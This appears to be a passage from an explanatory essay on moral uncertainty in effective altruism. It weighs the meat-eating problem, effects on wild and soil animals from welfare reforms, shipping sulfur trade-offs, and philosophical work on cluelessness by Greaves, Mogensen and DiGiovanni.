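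Those later effects make the time horizon important. Cleaner air saves lives within a year or so, while the oceans take decades to warm fully and ice sheets take centuries to melt. A short horizon therefore favours cutting sulfur, but it makes the ethanol policy look worse. If ships would otherwise have burned dirty fuel for another 30 years, the rule saves about 4.1 million lives. The earlier warming would outweigh that benefit if it set off damage that killed more than about 14,000 people a year for 300 years.

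The later harm may be smaller than that. Ships will presumably stop burning oil at some point, and the sulfur would have disappeared then anyway, so the rule mostly brings warming forward. Only damage that doesn't reverse, such as lost ice, would continue long afterwards. Keeping the pollution to avoid this harm would mean accepting another 137,000 deaths every year, mostly to benefit people who aren't born yet. Someone who gives future lives less weight, or who thinks it wrong to let people die from pollution for the sake of others, has little reason to hesitate about supporting the rule.

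The trade-off also depends on where ships burn the fuel, because far fewer people breathe the air over the open ocean. Partanen and colleagues (2013) simulated a rule that required very clean fuel near coasts and fuel with twice the usual sulfur elsewhere. This rule prevented about 35,000 deaths a year and slightly increased the cooling. A rule close to the one that took effect in 2020 prevented 48,000, about a third of the later estimate by Sofiev and colleagues, but removed most of the cooling. But adding sulfur deliberately would be a form of solar geoengineering, with the same risk of mitigation deterrence.

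## Estimates of farmed animal suffering caused by saving lives

A child whose life is saved by a bednet in Nigeria will probably eat chicken, eggs and fish for decades, and some of the animals that provide this food will suffer on farms. If their suffering outweighs the good in the child's life, the bednet does net harm. Writers used to call this worry the meat-eater problem, and many now call it the meat-eating problem. It also applies to interventions that raise incomes, because people tend to buy more meat as they get richer.

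The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its entry *Meat-eating problem* traces the problem to a 2009 post by Jesper Östman on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum. Östman had regarded charities for the poor as good, even if other causes were better, but he now worried that the more effective these charities were, the more harm they did.

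### Plant's argument

Michael Plant's *The Meat Eater Problem* (2022), the first rigorous treatment of the problem, starts from two beliefs that many people hold together, including the philosopher Peter Singer. One is that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must pull the child out, even if it ruins an expensive suit. The other is that eating meat from factory farms is wrong because the animals suffer.

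Plant argues that morality never requires us to choose the greater of two evils. If a drowning person is a dictator who will go on to torture thousands, a passer-by may let him drown. If an average stranger's diet causes so much suffering that saving the stranger is the greater evil, there would be no duty to rescue strangers either, for the same reason.

Plant roughly calculates whether diets cause that much suffering, counting only chickens for simplicity. About 9 billion chickens are born in the United States each year, and together they live about 1.44 billion years, or roughly five chicken-years per person. If an average hour on a chicken farm is as bad as an average human hour is good, the offset is 5. It falls to 1 only if people are five times as happy as the chickens are unhappy.

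Plant finds equal intensity plausible. He writes that most of his own waking hours feel only mildly good, while chickens bred for meat grow so fast that they spend the last fifth of their lives in chronic pain. Counting friendship, knowledge and health as well as happiness would preserve the duty to save lives only if these other goods were worth four times as much as happiness in an average life. Giving animals' wellbeing less weight would preserve it only if the discount were at least 80%. Meat substitutes would have to arrive soon to preserve it, because within eight years a 30-year-old with 40 years to live would cause enough suffering to equal the happiness he has left.

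Plant's argument applies only to people who already think meat eating is wrong because of animal suffering. He doesn't defend that belief, and he claims only that the conclusion is plausible enough for reasonable people to disagree about it. He also says the conclusion is far less plausible in poorer parts of the world, where most life-saving charities work, and claims only that the harm to animals reduces the value of saving a life there.

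One objection is that nobody can compare a chicken's misery with a person's happiness. Plant replies that people who condemn meat eating already make such comparisons, since they think the animals' suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating them. This reply is only partly convincing, because a rough comparison is enough to conclude that a chicken's suffering on a farm outweighs the pleasure of a few meals, while weighing five chicken-years against a year of human life requires a much more precise one.

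### Welfare ranges

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to replace this kind of introspection with a more systematic method of estimating welfare ranges, meaning how intense an animal's good and bad experiences can be relative to a human's. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, Rethink Priorities reviewed 90 traits across 11 species and estimated that pigs have about 52% of the human welfare range and chickens about 33%.

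Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* acknowledges that its figures depend on controversial assumptions. One is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. Another is that an animal's worst experiences can be about as intense as its best. The figures are also very uncertain. For shrimp, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0 and 1.15, so a shrimp might feel nothing or have more intense experiences than a person.

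Bob Fischer, who led the work, has since turned it into an academic book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which he announced in *New Open Access Book*. In July 2025 he said that Rethink Priorities now stands behind only the book's figures. Grilo (2025), in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, found that a simple formula matches them fairly well. If n is an animal's number of neurons and H is a human's, the welfare range is

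$$w = \left(\frac{n}{H}\right)^{k}$$

If k is about 0.19, the formula gives chickens a range of about 0.33. Vasco Grilo prefers a k of 0.5, which gives chickens 0.05 and shrimp 0.001. If k is 1, the range is proportional to the number of neurons, and a chicken's is below 0.003. No observation of chickens shows which value of k is right. A report for Rethink Priorities' project found no good evidence that neuron counts predict an animal's capacity for welfare.

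### A worked estimate for Nigeria

For each kind of animal, let a be the number a person eats in a year, t the time in years that each one spends on a farm, and s the share that comes from intensive farms. Let q be how bad a year on such a farm is, as a multiple of how good a very happy year would be for the same animal. If h is the value of a year of human life and animals outside intensive farms have neutral lives, the offset is

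$$r = \frac{1}{h}\sum a\,t\,s\,q\,w$$

The number of extra person-years doesn't affect the offset, because the human benefit and the harm to animals both grow in proportion to it. The exception is a person-affecting view, on which averted births reduce meat consumption without counting as a loss. On that view, if each life saved averted half a birth on average, the offset would be about 45% lower.

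Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, made such an estimate for several countries in 2022. He took the number of poultry birds and the output of fish farms from the website Our World in Data, and the supply of shrimp from Rethink Priorities. His poultry and fish figures therefore reflect what each country farms, which may differ from what its people eat. The table shows his figures for Nigeria, where GiveWell funds life-saving programmes. It then replaces Rethink Priorities' original welfare ranges with the neuron-based ones that Grilo preferred in 2025. (The second fish figure assumes the same proportional cut as for chickens.)

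| | Poultry | Farmed fish | Farmed shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-years per person-year | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.08 |
| How bad a farm year is (q) | 2.27 | 2.27 | 8.55 |
| Rethink Priorities' welfare range | 0.33 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| Harm with that range | 0.84 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Neuron-based welfare range | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Harm with that range | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Grilo values a year of Nigerian life at 0.91, which is 1 minus the average loss from illness and disability. (He gives q as 7.13 for shrimp, but his weights and result imply 8.55.) With Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, the offset is 2.31, so saving a life does more than twice as much harm as good. With the neuron-based ranges, the offset is 0.21. Only the welfare ranges differ between the two calculations, so they account for the change in sign. If Rethink Priorities' ranges for all three kinds of animal were reduced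 in proportion, the sign would change when the chicken's range reached about 0.14.

Other inputs can change the result too. Shrimp account for half of the harm in Grilo's calculation, but he assumed that the farmed share of the shrimp Nigerians eat matches the world average. If all their shrimp were wild-caught, the offset would be 1.12. He also treated every bird, including any village hens, as if it lived on a conventional farm for meat chickens. Without the shrimp, the offset drops below 1 if as few as 14% of the birds have neutral lives.

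The values for q are also hard to reconcile with the welfare ranges. If an animal's worst experiences are only as intense as its best, a year on a farm can hardly be 2 or 8 times as bad as a very happy year is good. Grilo could reply that even a very happy year falls well short of the best an animal can feel. But capping q at 1 lowers the offset from 2.31 to 0.64, even if Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges are kept.

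A similar correction for humans pushes the estimate back up. Grilo treats a year in good health as nearly the best possible year, while Plant describes ordinary life as only mildly good. With q capped at 1, saving a life would still do net harm if the average human year were less than about 58% as good as a very happy one.

Researchers could measure some of these inputs. They could survey families about what they eat and where the animals come from, and assign cash transfers by lottery to see how much more meat recipients buy. No experiment measures how intense a chicken's pain is on a human scale, or how good an average human year is on the same scale. Grilo's offset of 2.31 depends on guesses about both, so it can't show that harm is more likely than not.

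Grilo reported a range of 1.12 to 45.3 for Nigeria by varying only the welfare range of shrimp, and said he wasn't confident that saving lives there was harmful. He asked GiveWell to explain why it leaves out farmed animals even though it adjusts its models for effects as small as 1%. Earlier, he estimated that farmed animal suffering cancelled only 8.72% of the benefit of GiveWell's top charities. That estimate was for the charities' recipients, not the average Nigerian, and left out future growth in consumption.

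### Estimates for extra income

EA Forum also quotes an estimate that each extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, but warns against taking it literally. The estimate comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Economic Growth on Meat Consumption* by Kyle Bogosian, writing as kbog (2015). He took a finding that people in African countries eat 1.66 kg more meat a year for each $1,000 of income per head, and used UN food statistics to divide this increase among types of animal. He then multiplied each amount by another writer's guess at the suffering caused by producing a kilogram of that meat.

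Chickens and rabbits account for most of the total, at 0.65 to 138 days. The range is wide mainly because kbog allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which was a guess. The days are also weighted by guesswork to count for more when conditions are worse, so they aren't calendar days. The original finding compares richer countries with poorer ones, so it may not show what a poor family buys when its income rises. A single transfer of $1,000 also isn't the same as $1,000 every year.

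*kbog did an oopsie new meat eater problem numbers* (2019) corrects a serious mistake that kbog found in his own analysis more than three years after writing it. He reports that he had misread his source, and that people in African countries do eat more fish as incomes rise. His corrected figure made the harm to animals from an extra $1,000 equal to lowering one person's welfare by 2 points for a year, on a scale from −100 to +100. He took this to be about 4% of the difference in average welfare between India and Canada.

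He concluded that the direct effect of economic growth was unclear, but made an exception for lifting people out of serious poverty, because extra money improves their lives so much. He has since marked the corrected figure as out of date as well.

### Whether more meat means more suffering

If farmed animals have lives worth living, their welfare adds to the benefit of saving a person. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a positive score, though he rated caged laying hens as much better off dead. Nick Laing, who works in northern Uganda, wrote in the discussion of *How do you deal with the "meat eater" problem* (sammyboiz, 2024) that villagers there eat little meat, none of it from factory farms. Most village chickens live four to nine months, and he was about 70% sure that their lives were good overall.

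Another contributor, Fai, who had researched African livestock farming, thought most free-range chickens in poor countries probably had bad lives because of untreated disease, rough transport and painful slaughter. Fai and Laing seem to know much the same facts, so they disagree mostly about how many good days it takes to outweigh a bad death.

They agreed that factory farming is spreading. Fai found 18 Chinese makers of cages for meat chickens, ten of which were trying to sell them in Africa. Laing said that most roadside chicken in northern Uganda now comes from intensive farms. Ten years earlier, he said, fried street chicken was uncommon and the birds were mostly local. This matters because a child saved today may eat meat for another half-century. If a saved Nigerian child ate, on average over a lifetime, as many farmed animals a year as the average person worldwide did in 2022, even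 the neuron-based offset would rise from 0.21 to about 1.15. But over that time, farm conditions may improve and cheap substitutes may replace some of the meat.

Counting wild animals could reverse the result. In 2025 Grilo argued that saving lives cheaply may be one of the best ways to help animals. He guesses that soil animals have bad lives, and more people need more farmland, which holds fewer of these animals. If soil nematodes (tiny worms) have good lives, he would conclude that saving people is harmful. Plant left wild animals out because he thought their effect was too uncertain.

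### Giving to animal charities as well

Some people who care about animals think the question is a distraction. The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to kbog in 2015, imagined two programmes. One does 100 units of good for people per dollar and might do 1 unit of harm to animals, while the other does 100 units of good for animals. A donor who worries about the harm can offset it by moving about 1% of the money to the second programme. Similarly, Ben Millwood wrote in sammyboiz's discussion that by far the biggest harm a health charity donor does to animals is not giving the money to an animal charity.

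In his 2024 post, Grilo estimated that offsetting the harm an average person causes to poultry and farmed aquatic animals in a year would cost $2.98 through campaigns to get hens out of cages, or $8.20 through campaigns to improve the lives of meat chickens. His lower harm estimate for Nigeria implies a cost of roughly $0.50 to $1.30 a year, or $30 to $80 over 60 years, whereas saving a life typically costs several thousand dollars. Offsetting harm to chickens by helping other chickens also avoids the most uncertain input in the estimate, which is how to weigh chickens' welfare against people's.

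Also donating to an animal charity doesn't settle the sign of the health programme by itself. As sammyboiz objected, the worry was that saving lives might be worse than doing nothing. Plant adds that a utilitarian who believed this should give to the animal charity and still not save the life. Paying for both appeals more to someone who doesn't know the sign and wants to avoid doing harm on either view.

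### Rescue as a duty

Many people think we have to save a drowning child whatever the child will later eat. A GiveWell employee, replying to Grilo in a personal capacity, said they would reject any moral weight for animals that made saving children harmful, and admitted they had no rigorous philosophical defence of this. Another commenter called that motivated reasoning. But welfare ranges are so uncertain that it can be reasonable to be more confident that saving a child is good than that a chicken's welfare range is 0.33. Someone who rejects a high range for this reason should also use a lower range when judging animal charities.

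People who reject utilitarianism may still face this problem. A commenter on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* pointed out that people who care about satisfying preferences rather than maximising pleasure can reach the same conclusion, because farming also frustrates animals' preferences.

Plant also considers two ways of defending the duty that don't depend on adding up all the consequences. One is to give less weight to harm that somebody else does later. He thinks this discount would be small, perhaps 10%, which hardly matters if the offset is 5. The other is to deny that many small harms can add up to something as bad as a death, just as no number of headaches seems to. But a chicken raised for meat is awake for about 750 hours in its life, and if most of those hours are at least as bad as a headache, its suffering is not a small harm.

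Plant thinks we have a duty to save lives only because doing so is usually very good, and that the duty disappears when it isn't, as with the drowning dictator. The dictator may be a poor comparison, since he deserves less help because of what he intends to do, while a child who will eat chicken has done nothing wrong. Plant responds by imagining a dictator who is under a spell and so not to blame for his crimes. Most people would probably still let him drown if that were the only way to stop the torture. But many people also think a drowning child has a claim to help that doesn't depend on how much good the rescue does overall. On that view, a passer-by should save the child even if the offset is above 1, so knowing the sign would not be enough to decide what to do.

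## Wild animals, insects and the side effects of animal welfare campaigns

A donor who worries that people saved by health charities will eat more animals can also give to an animal charity, but animal campaigns have unwanted effects too. If people eat less beef, some pasture turns back into scrub or forest and wild animals move in. If a law improves the lives of chickens, chicken costs more and some shoppers buy shrimp instead. Hardly anyone has measured these effects, and by some estimates they are many times larger than the benefit to farmed animals.

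### How eating less meat could add wild animals

In 2013 Carl Shulman pointed out that livestock take up land that would otherwise support wild animals. In the figures he used, a square metre of tropical rainforest grows plants containing about 2,000 grams of carbon a year, and temperate forest about 1,250, compared with 650 for cropland. People and livestock eat much of what the cropland grows. A diet with less meat needs less farmland, so it could leave more food for wild animals and increase their numbers.

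If only mammals and birds count, growing crops has a modest effect on wild animals. Reducing Suffering's *Crop cultivation and wild animals* reports an estimate by Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan that an extra hectare of crops prevents 30 mammal and bird life-years. But an average hectare also holds hundreds of millions of mites, springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects) and other invertebrates. These invertebrates dominate the total unless their experiences count for almost nothing.

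Eating meat leads to the loss of wild habitat, which is a large additional harm if wild animals mostly have good lives but prevents suffering if their lives are mostly bad. Shulman took no side on this, but he criticised advocates who thought wild animals suffered more in total than farmed ones, yet promoted veganism as a cost-effective way to reduce suffering in the short term. The advocates could reply that new vegans will eventually want to help wild animals too. DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, thinks this reply is weak because the benefit would come later than the harm and would depend on a complicated social change.

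For a campaign that changes farmland by L hectares, the effect on wild animals is roughly

$$W = L \times d \times v$$

where d is the change in the number of wild animals when a hectare becomes farmland, and v is the average welfare of one of those animals over a year. An error about the sign of any one factor reverses the answer, though two errors cancel out. Someone who is 70% sure of each sign, independently, is therefore only about 53% sure of the sign of W. (The formula also ignores changes in how the animals live and die, for instance when farmers spray them with pesticide.)

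### Whether wild lives are good on average

The argument that wild animals' average welfare is negative starts with reproduction. In a stable population, each breeding pair leaves about two offspring that survive to breed. If a female lays 1,000 eggs over her lifetime, about 998 of the young die before breeding, many of them soon after hatching. In Reducing Suffering's *Vegetarianism and wild animals*, the researcher Brian Tomasik adds that some insects have a life expectancy of days or weeks and that most deaths are quite painful. He concludes that wild animals as a whole probably experience more suffering than enjoyment.

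Shulman objected that even short-lived animals spend very little of their lives dying. Suppose an insect lives for ten days and takes an hour to die. Its death outweighs the rest of its life only if that hour is more than 239 times as bad as an ordinary hour is good. Being eaten alive may be that bad, but nobody knows how good an ordinary hour is for an insect, or whether insects feel anything. The shortest-lived animals also have the simplest nervous systems, which makes them the least likely to suffer much.

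The objection is weaker for young that die within minutes of hatching, since they don't live long enough to have good hours that could outweigh their deaths. Better field data would show how long animals live and what kills them, but people would still have to decide how much mild contentment makes up for a bad death, as in the argument about village chickens.

### Animals in the soil

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined counts from about 500 sites. It estimated that the world's soils hold about 10 million trillion arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and springtails), give or take a factor of two, and that about 95% of them are mites and springtails. Average densities range from about 1,000 per square metre in deserts to 200,000 in boreal forest.

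The global total is more reliable than the figures for each type of land, which are needed to estimate the effect of farming. Rosenberg and colleagues list mites and springtails in cropland among the major gaps in the data. They also say that researchers have sampled mostly in rich countries, and in seasons when arthropods are plentiful.

Crops seem to reduce soil life in most places. *Response of soil fauna to land use intensification in a global meta-analysis* reports fewer nematodes in arable fields than in undisturbed ecosystems, and finds mites and springtails particularly vulnerable to intensive farming. But *Soil food-web energy fluxes reveal diverse responses to smallholder land-use choices* (2025), a study of small farms in a temperate forest region, found higher soil animal biomass in seasonal crops and sheep-grazed meadows. So even the sign of d can vary from place to place.

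The effect of losing pasture is disputed. DiGiovanni, who gives priority to reducing intense suffering and thinks most wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy, considers it the clearest case of harm. When cropland returns to nature, there are more invertebrates, but fewer of them die painfully from pesticides. Returning pasture to nature has no such offsetting benefit. Tomasik shares DiGiovanni's pessimism about wild lives but is much less sure how pasture affects the number of invertebrates. He thinks there is a decent chance that grazing increases it, especially in dry regions where farmers irrigate. If so, losing pasture would be beneficial on DiGiovanni's view.

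On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik roughly calculates what happens when a typical American stops eating meat for a year. He assumes that grazing reduces springtail numbers and that springtails have bad lives. He compares other animals' sentience with a springtail's using weights that he admits he made up.

| Animal | Change in number | Days lived | Intensity of suffering | Weight | Change in suffering (million springtail-days) |
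|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | −0.07 | 402 | 1 | 100,000 | −3 |
| Pigs | −0.3 | 183 | 3 | 200,000 | −33 |
| Chickens | −14.9 | 42 | 5 | 20,000 | −63 |
| Springtails | +3.5 million | 37 | 1 | 1 | +130 |

The total is a rise of 31 million springtail-days, so on these numbers becoming vegetarian does net harm. But Tomasik also estimates that a chicken has about 40,000 times as many neurons as a springtail, and a cow 500,000 times as many. Using those ratios as the weights, with the figure for pigs unchanged, gives a fall of about 42 million instead. Using the square roots of the ratios cuts the chickens' share from 63 million to less than 1 million, so the effect on springtails determines whether the total rises or falls. If grazing increases springtail numbers, vegetarianism reduces suffering whichever weights he chooses.

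### Soil animals and chicken reforms

Giving farmed chickens better lives also changes land use. Grilo (2025), in *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful*, compared conventional broilers (chickens raised for meat) with the slower-growing breeds that campaigners prefer. The slower birds need 3.70 kg of feed for each kilogram of meat instead of 2.75 kg, and growing the extra feed takes about two square metres of cropland for a year. Grilo divided Rosenberg and colleagues' estimate by the world's land area to get 671 million arthropods per hectare, then guessed that new cropland removes 30% of them. Each kilogram of chicken from the slower breeds would then mean about 41,000 fewer arthropod-years than a kilogram from conventional broilers.

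To compare this with the chickens' gain, he had to guess how much an arthropod can feel and how far its average life is from neutral. He estimated that the effect on arthropods was 46 times the benefit to broilers and, for moving laying hens out of cages, 3.4 times the benefit to the hens. He doesn't know whether the effect on arthropods is good or bad. His uncertainty about how much they can feel alone means the figure of 46 could be anywhere from 0 to about 1,700.

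The high ratio also depends on arthropods' lives being far from neutral. Grilo assumed that an average life is either a quarter as good as a fully healthy one or equally far below neutral. If the true average is within about half a per cent of neutral on that scale, the effect on arthropods is smaller than the effect on broilers.

Even the direction of the change in cropland is uncertain. In *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites*, Grilo later calculated that higher prices would cut demand enough to reduce cropland overall, despite the extra feed per bird. He still thinks the effect on soil animals could be larger than the effect on chickens, even counting only ants and termites. A chicken has about 2,500 times as many neurons as an ant. Grilo considers it reasonable to ignore that ratio, square it, or choose anything in between, so a chicken's welfare range could be anywhere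 from equal to an ant's to about 6 million times as large.

As with unmeasured long-run effects, a broiler reform still does good in expectation if its effect on arthropods is as likely to be good as bad. But that assumption may be an arbitrary guess.

### Smaller animals and other side effects on farms

Some side effects involve only farmed animals, which makes them easier to study. The best known is a shift towards eating smaller animals. A beef animal yields roughly 200 kg of meat and a broiler about 1.8 kg, so replacing one beef animal takes about 110 chickens. In Tomasik's table, a chicken has a fifth of a cow's moral weight but suffers five times as intensely, so a day of its life is as bad as a day of a cow's. The 110 chickens live a total of 4,620 days and the cow lives 402, so the switch causes more than 11 times as much suffering on farms.

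A carbon tax on food could encourage people to switch from beef to chicken, because cattle produce far more greenhouse gas per kilogram of meat. People also replace red meat with chicken for their health or for the environment. Fish and shrimp are smaller still, so moving from chicken to shrimp can again multiply the number of animals eaten. Tomasik suggests asking people to cut down on chicken but not necessarily beef, whereas most large campaigns promote giving up all meat.

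DiGiovanni lists other ways a campaign could backfire. If campaigners block a factory farm in one country, shops may import meat from worse farms abroad, which works like carbon leakage. A subsidy for kinder methods may make farming more profitable and lead farmers to raise more animals. Lower demand for wild fish can eventually increase the catch, for instance if overfished stocks recover.

Welfare reforms can also hurt the animals they are meant to help. Hens outside cages can injure themselves flying into perches, and in large flocks they sometimes peck each other to death. These injuries probably don't cancel the benefit of leaving a cage. Grilo scores a year in a cage at −0.563 and a year in a barn at −0.111, where a year of healthy human life is 1. If he is roughly right, moving a hen to a barn removes about four fifths of her suffering, and the injuries would have to be far worse than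 he assumes for the move to harm her overall.

Stunning fish before slaughter is less certain to help. A good electric stun makes a fish unconscious, but a botched one adds a painful shock to the death it would have had anyway. If a failed stun adds as much pain as a successful one removes, stunning increases pain overall only when more than half of the attempts fail. If a failed stun adds three times as much pain as a successful one removes, the threshold is a quarter. Slaughterhouses can measure how often stunning fails, so this is one of the few uncertainties in the field that ordinary inspection could settle.

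### A hypothetical chicken reform

DiGiovanni shows how such doubts combine, using a hypothetical reform that reduces each chicken's suffering by 5% to 30%. The reform also raises the price of chicken and eggs, so some people eat more fish and shrimp instead, which he supposes adds 0.5% to 25% of the chickens' original suffering. In the best case, total suffering falls by 29.5%, and in the worst, it rises by 20%. The offset, which is the suffering added divided by the suffering prevented, therefore ranges from about 0.02 to 5.

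A small change in diets could produce a figure as high as 25%, even if most people kept buying chicken. Suppose chicken sales fall by 1%, and shrimp replace a twentieth of the lost meat. Producing a kilogram of chicken takes about 23 chicken-days. A kilogram of shrimp contains nearly 100 animals, so if each spends four months on a farm, producing it takes more than 11,000 shrimp-days. The extra shrimp then spend nearly 25 days on farms for every 100 days that chickens do.

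DiGiovanni's calculation gives a year of a shrimp's suffering the same weight as a year of a chicken's. Under Rethink Priorities' earlier welfare ranges, a shrimp would count for less than a tenth as much. The 25% would then fall to about 2.3%, and even the worst case would be a small net benefit. If people switched to farmed fish instead, the worst case would still be very slightly harmful.

An analyst could also average over the possibilities. If every value in both ranges is equally likely, the reform reduces suffering by 4.75% on average and has about a one in three chance of doing harm. Spreading the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low values, lowers the chance of harm to a little under one in five. DiGiovanni considers any such choice of average arbitrary. Both averages are positive, though, and to get a negative one, a sceptic would have to justify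 giving much more weight to the bad end of the ranges.

DiGiovanni also deliberately chose a marginal reform as the example, assuming that campaigners have already exhausted the best-known broiler reforms. Those reforms have a much larger margin for error, since Grilo estimates that slower-growing breeds cut suffering by about 90% per kilogram of meat. Even if substitution added 25%, suffering on farms would fall by about 65%. DiGiovanni also accepts that good evidence on substitution may be obtainable. Shop sales before and after a price rise would be an obvious source.

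### Bird-safe glass

Conservation measures raise the same questions. Loss and colleagues (2014) estimate that windows may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. Glass with a visible pattern prevents many of these collisions, and cities including New York and Washington, DC have passed rules on it.

For the birds alone, the benefit is likely but not certain. Some die at once when they hit a window, while others live with fractures or internal injuries for hours or weeks. A bird that avoids the window might live another year or two, and then a predator will most likely kill it. The glass helps the bird unless that later death is worse than the collision by enough to outweigh the extra life.

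If insects matter morally, the sign is much less clear. A bird that eats 100 insects a day (an invented figure) would eat about 55,000 more if it lived another 18 months. Many of those insects would have died soon anyway, perhaps more painfully, and eating them may leave food for other insects. Scavengers that feed on dead birds under windows would also lose food.

How much saving birds from windows affects insects depends largely on what limits the number of birds. If the limit is food or nesting sites, a bird saved from a window takes the place of one that would otherwise have survived, and insect numbers hardly change. Arnold and Zink (2011) found no detectable effect of collisions on bird populations, but other experts dispute the result. If the paper is wrong, the glass may affect far more insects than birds. Hospitals and roads change insect numbers too, and some people who work on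 wild animal welfare complain that only their projects are expected to account for these effects.

### Reforms that leave animal numbers alone

One response is to choose interventions that change how animals die without changing how many there are. Fishing crews could stun wild-caught fish before killing them. Pest controllers could use contraceptives instead of poison to control rats on islands, and farmers could switch to insecticides that kill faster. If an intervention doesn't change the final number of animals, advocates have less need to know whether wild animals' lives are good.

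DiGiovanni tentatively favours better slaughter methods for farmed invertebrates, such as grinding insects so that they die almost instantly. Changing the last minutes of life is less likely than changing living conditions to make farming more efficient by accident. Invertebrate farms also use little land. If their products become more expensive, buyers will mostly switch to larger animals, so fewer animals suffer.

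Some doubts remain. Farms that stop buying insects for feed may buy fishmeal instead, and replacing many shrimp with fewer fish is an improvement only if a fish doesn't suffer far more than a shrimp. The fertility drugs leave rats alive for longer, so the rats keep eating birds' eggs. Any method that raises food prices can still change diets and therefore farmland. In May 2025 Grilo expected slaughter reforms to affect wild animals much less than other reforms do. He later wrote that he still didn't know whether stunning shrimp increases or decreases total welfare, because it may affect soil animals and microorganisms.

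A donation can also change what other donors fund. If a gift fills the budget of a charity that improves shrimp slaughter, a donor who was going to fund that charity may give to a campaign against beef instead. DiGiovanni thinks this risk is smaller for work on invertebrates, because few other donors are interested in it.

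## The argument that every cause is uncertain about its total effects

Karnofsky said that bednets, judged by their effects on all future generations, have close to a 50/50 chance of doing good. Philosophers have a general argument for claims like this. An action's consequences never stop, so its total effect includes centuries of events that nobody can foresee. The argument doesn't depend on any particular side effect, such as effects on chickens or soil animals.

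Greaves gives the best-known version of this argument in *Cluelessness* (2016). She thinks part of the worry is harmless and part may be serious.

### Simple cluelessness

Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

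These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, their total will typically be about 100 units away from zero, far more than the good of helping one person across a road. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that any act will turn out better than its alternative.

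She argues that this shouldn't affect decisions. Helping the lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, through an exactly matching chain of events. There is no reason to think either chain is more likely, so they should get equal probability. They then cancel out when the two actions' expected values are compared, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. Similarly, the long-run term in the earlier example had a mean of zero, so it changed the odds of harm but not the expected value.

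In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a priest's story about a boy who saved another boy, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences that the rescuer had no reason to expect.

The philosopher James Lenman rejects this use of equal probabilities, and the principle behind it leads to contradictions if you apply it everywhere. Suppose you know only that somebody will take a book from a shelf. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of a red book seems to be a half, but if you list ten colours, it seems to be a tenth. Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly where the principle applies, but she thinks it clearly applies to matching stories about the old lady, just as it does to a coin you know nothing about.

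Near-even odds of doing good overall are therefore not a particular problem for AI safety, because they also apply to helping somebody across the road. Karnofsky's "50+ε%" is troubling only if the reasons to expect benefit and the reasons to expect harm don't match one for one.

### Complex cluelessness

Sometimes they don't, and the result is complex cluelessness, in which specific but dissimilar reasons pull in opposite directions.

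Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators count the 60 or so years of life that a saved child gains but leave out the disputed effect on population. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so there is no obvious justification for giving the two equal probabilities. Greaves also cites a worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments provide less and citizens stop demanding more.

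Greaves is tentative about how much this matters. Choosing a degree, having children and even giving up caffeine involve the same kind of uncertainty, and most people make these choices without being paralysed. She concludes that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or she hasn't yet found what makes it worrying.

### One act with two signs

Suppose that a donation for bednets does 10 units of good for the children it saves. The resulting change in population then does either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and p is the probability of harm. (All the numbers are invented.) The expected value is

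$$10 + 100(1-p) - 100p = 110 - 200p$$

If p is 0.4, the donation is worth 30 units, and if p is 0.6, it is worth −10. The sign changes at 0.55. A donor who has read all the evidence may find no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. Philosophers who favour imprecise probabilities think the donor should keep both, representing their beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

This requires a new decision rule. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen finds plausible, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Neither donating nor doing nothing is better by this rule, so the donor may do either.

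That doesn't make the two options equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the donation would make it the better choice. But raising its direct benefit from 10 to 11 only changes the two expected values to 31 and −9, so the donor still can't determine which option is better.

Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative beats it under any of the probabilities. This rule would forbid both donating and not donating. She finds the view that there is no fact about which is permissible more promising, since it would explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

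Mogensen applies the maximality rule to the choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which most effective altruists consider easy. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for a little under $4,500.

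If a wish is worth 1 unit and has no indirect effects, bednets are 29 units better when p is 0.4 and 11 units worse when p is 0.6. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer either to the other. He argues that nobody has a convincing decision theory that gives weight to long-run effects, accounts for how uncertain they are and still produces the usual ranking of charities. He doesn't present his conclusion as advice to donors.

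### Effects nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen discuss effects that people can at least describe, such as population growth. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that many important consequences haven't occurred to anyone, and that an estimate of expected value has to allow for them too.

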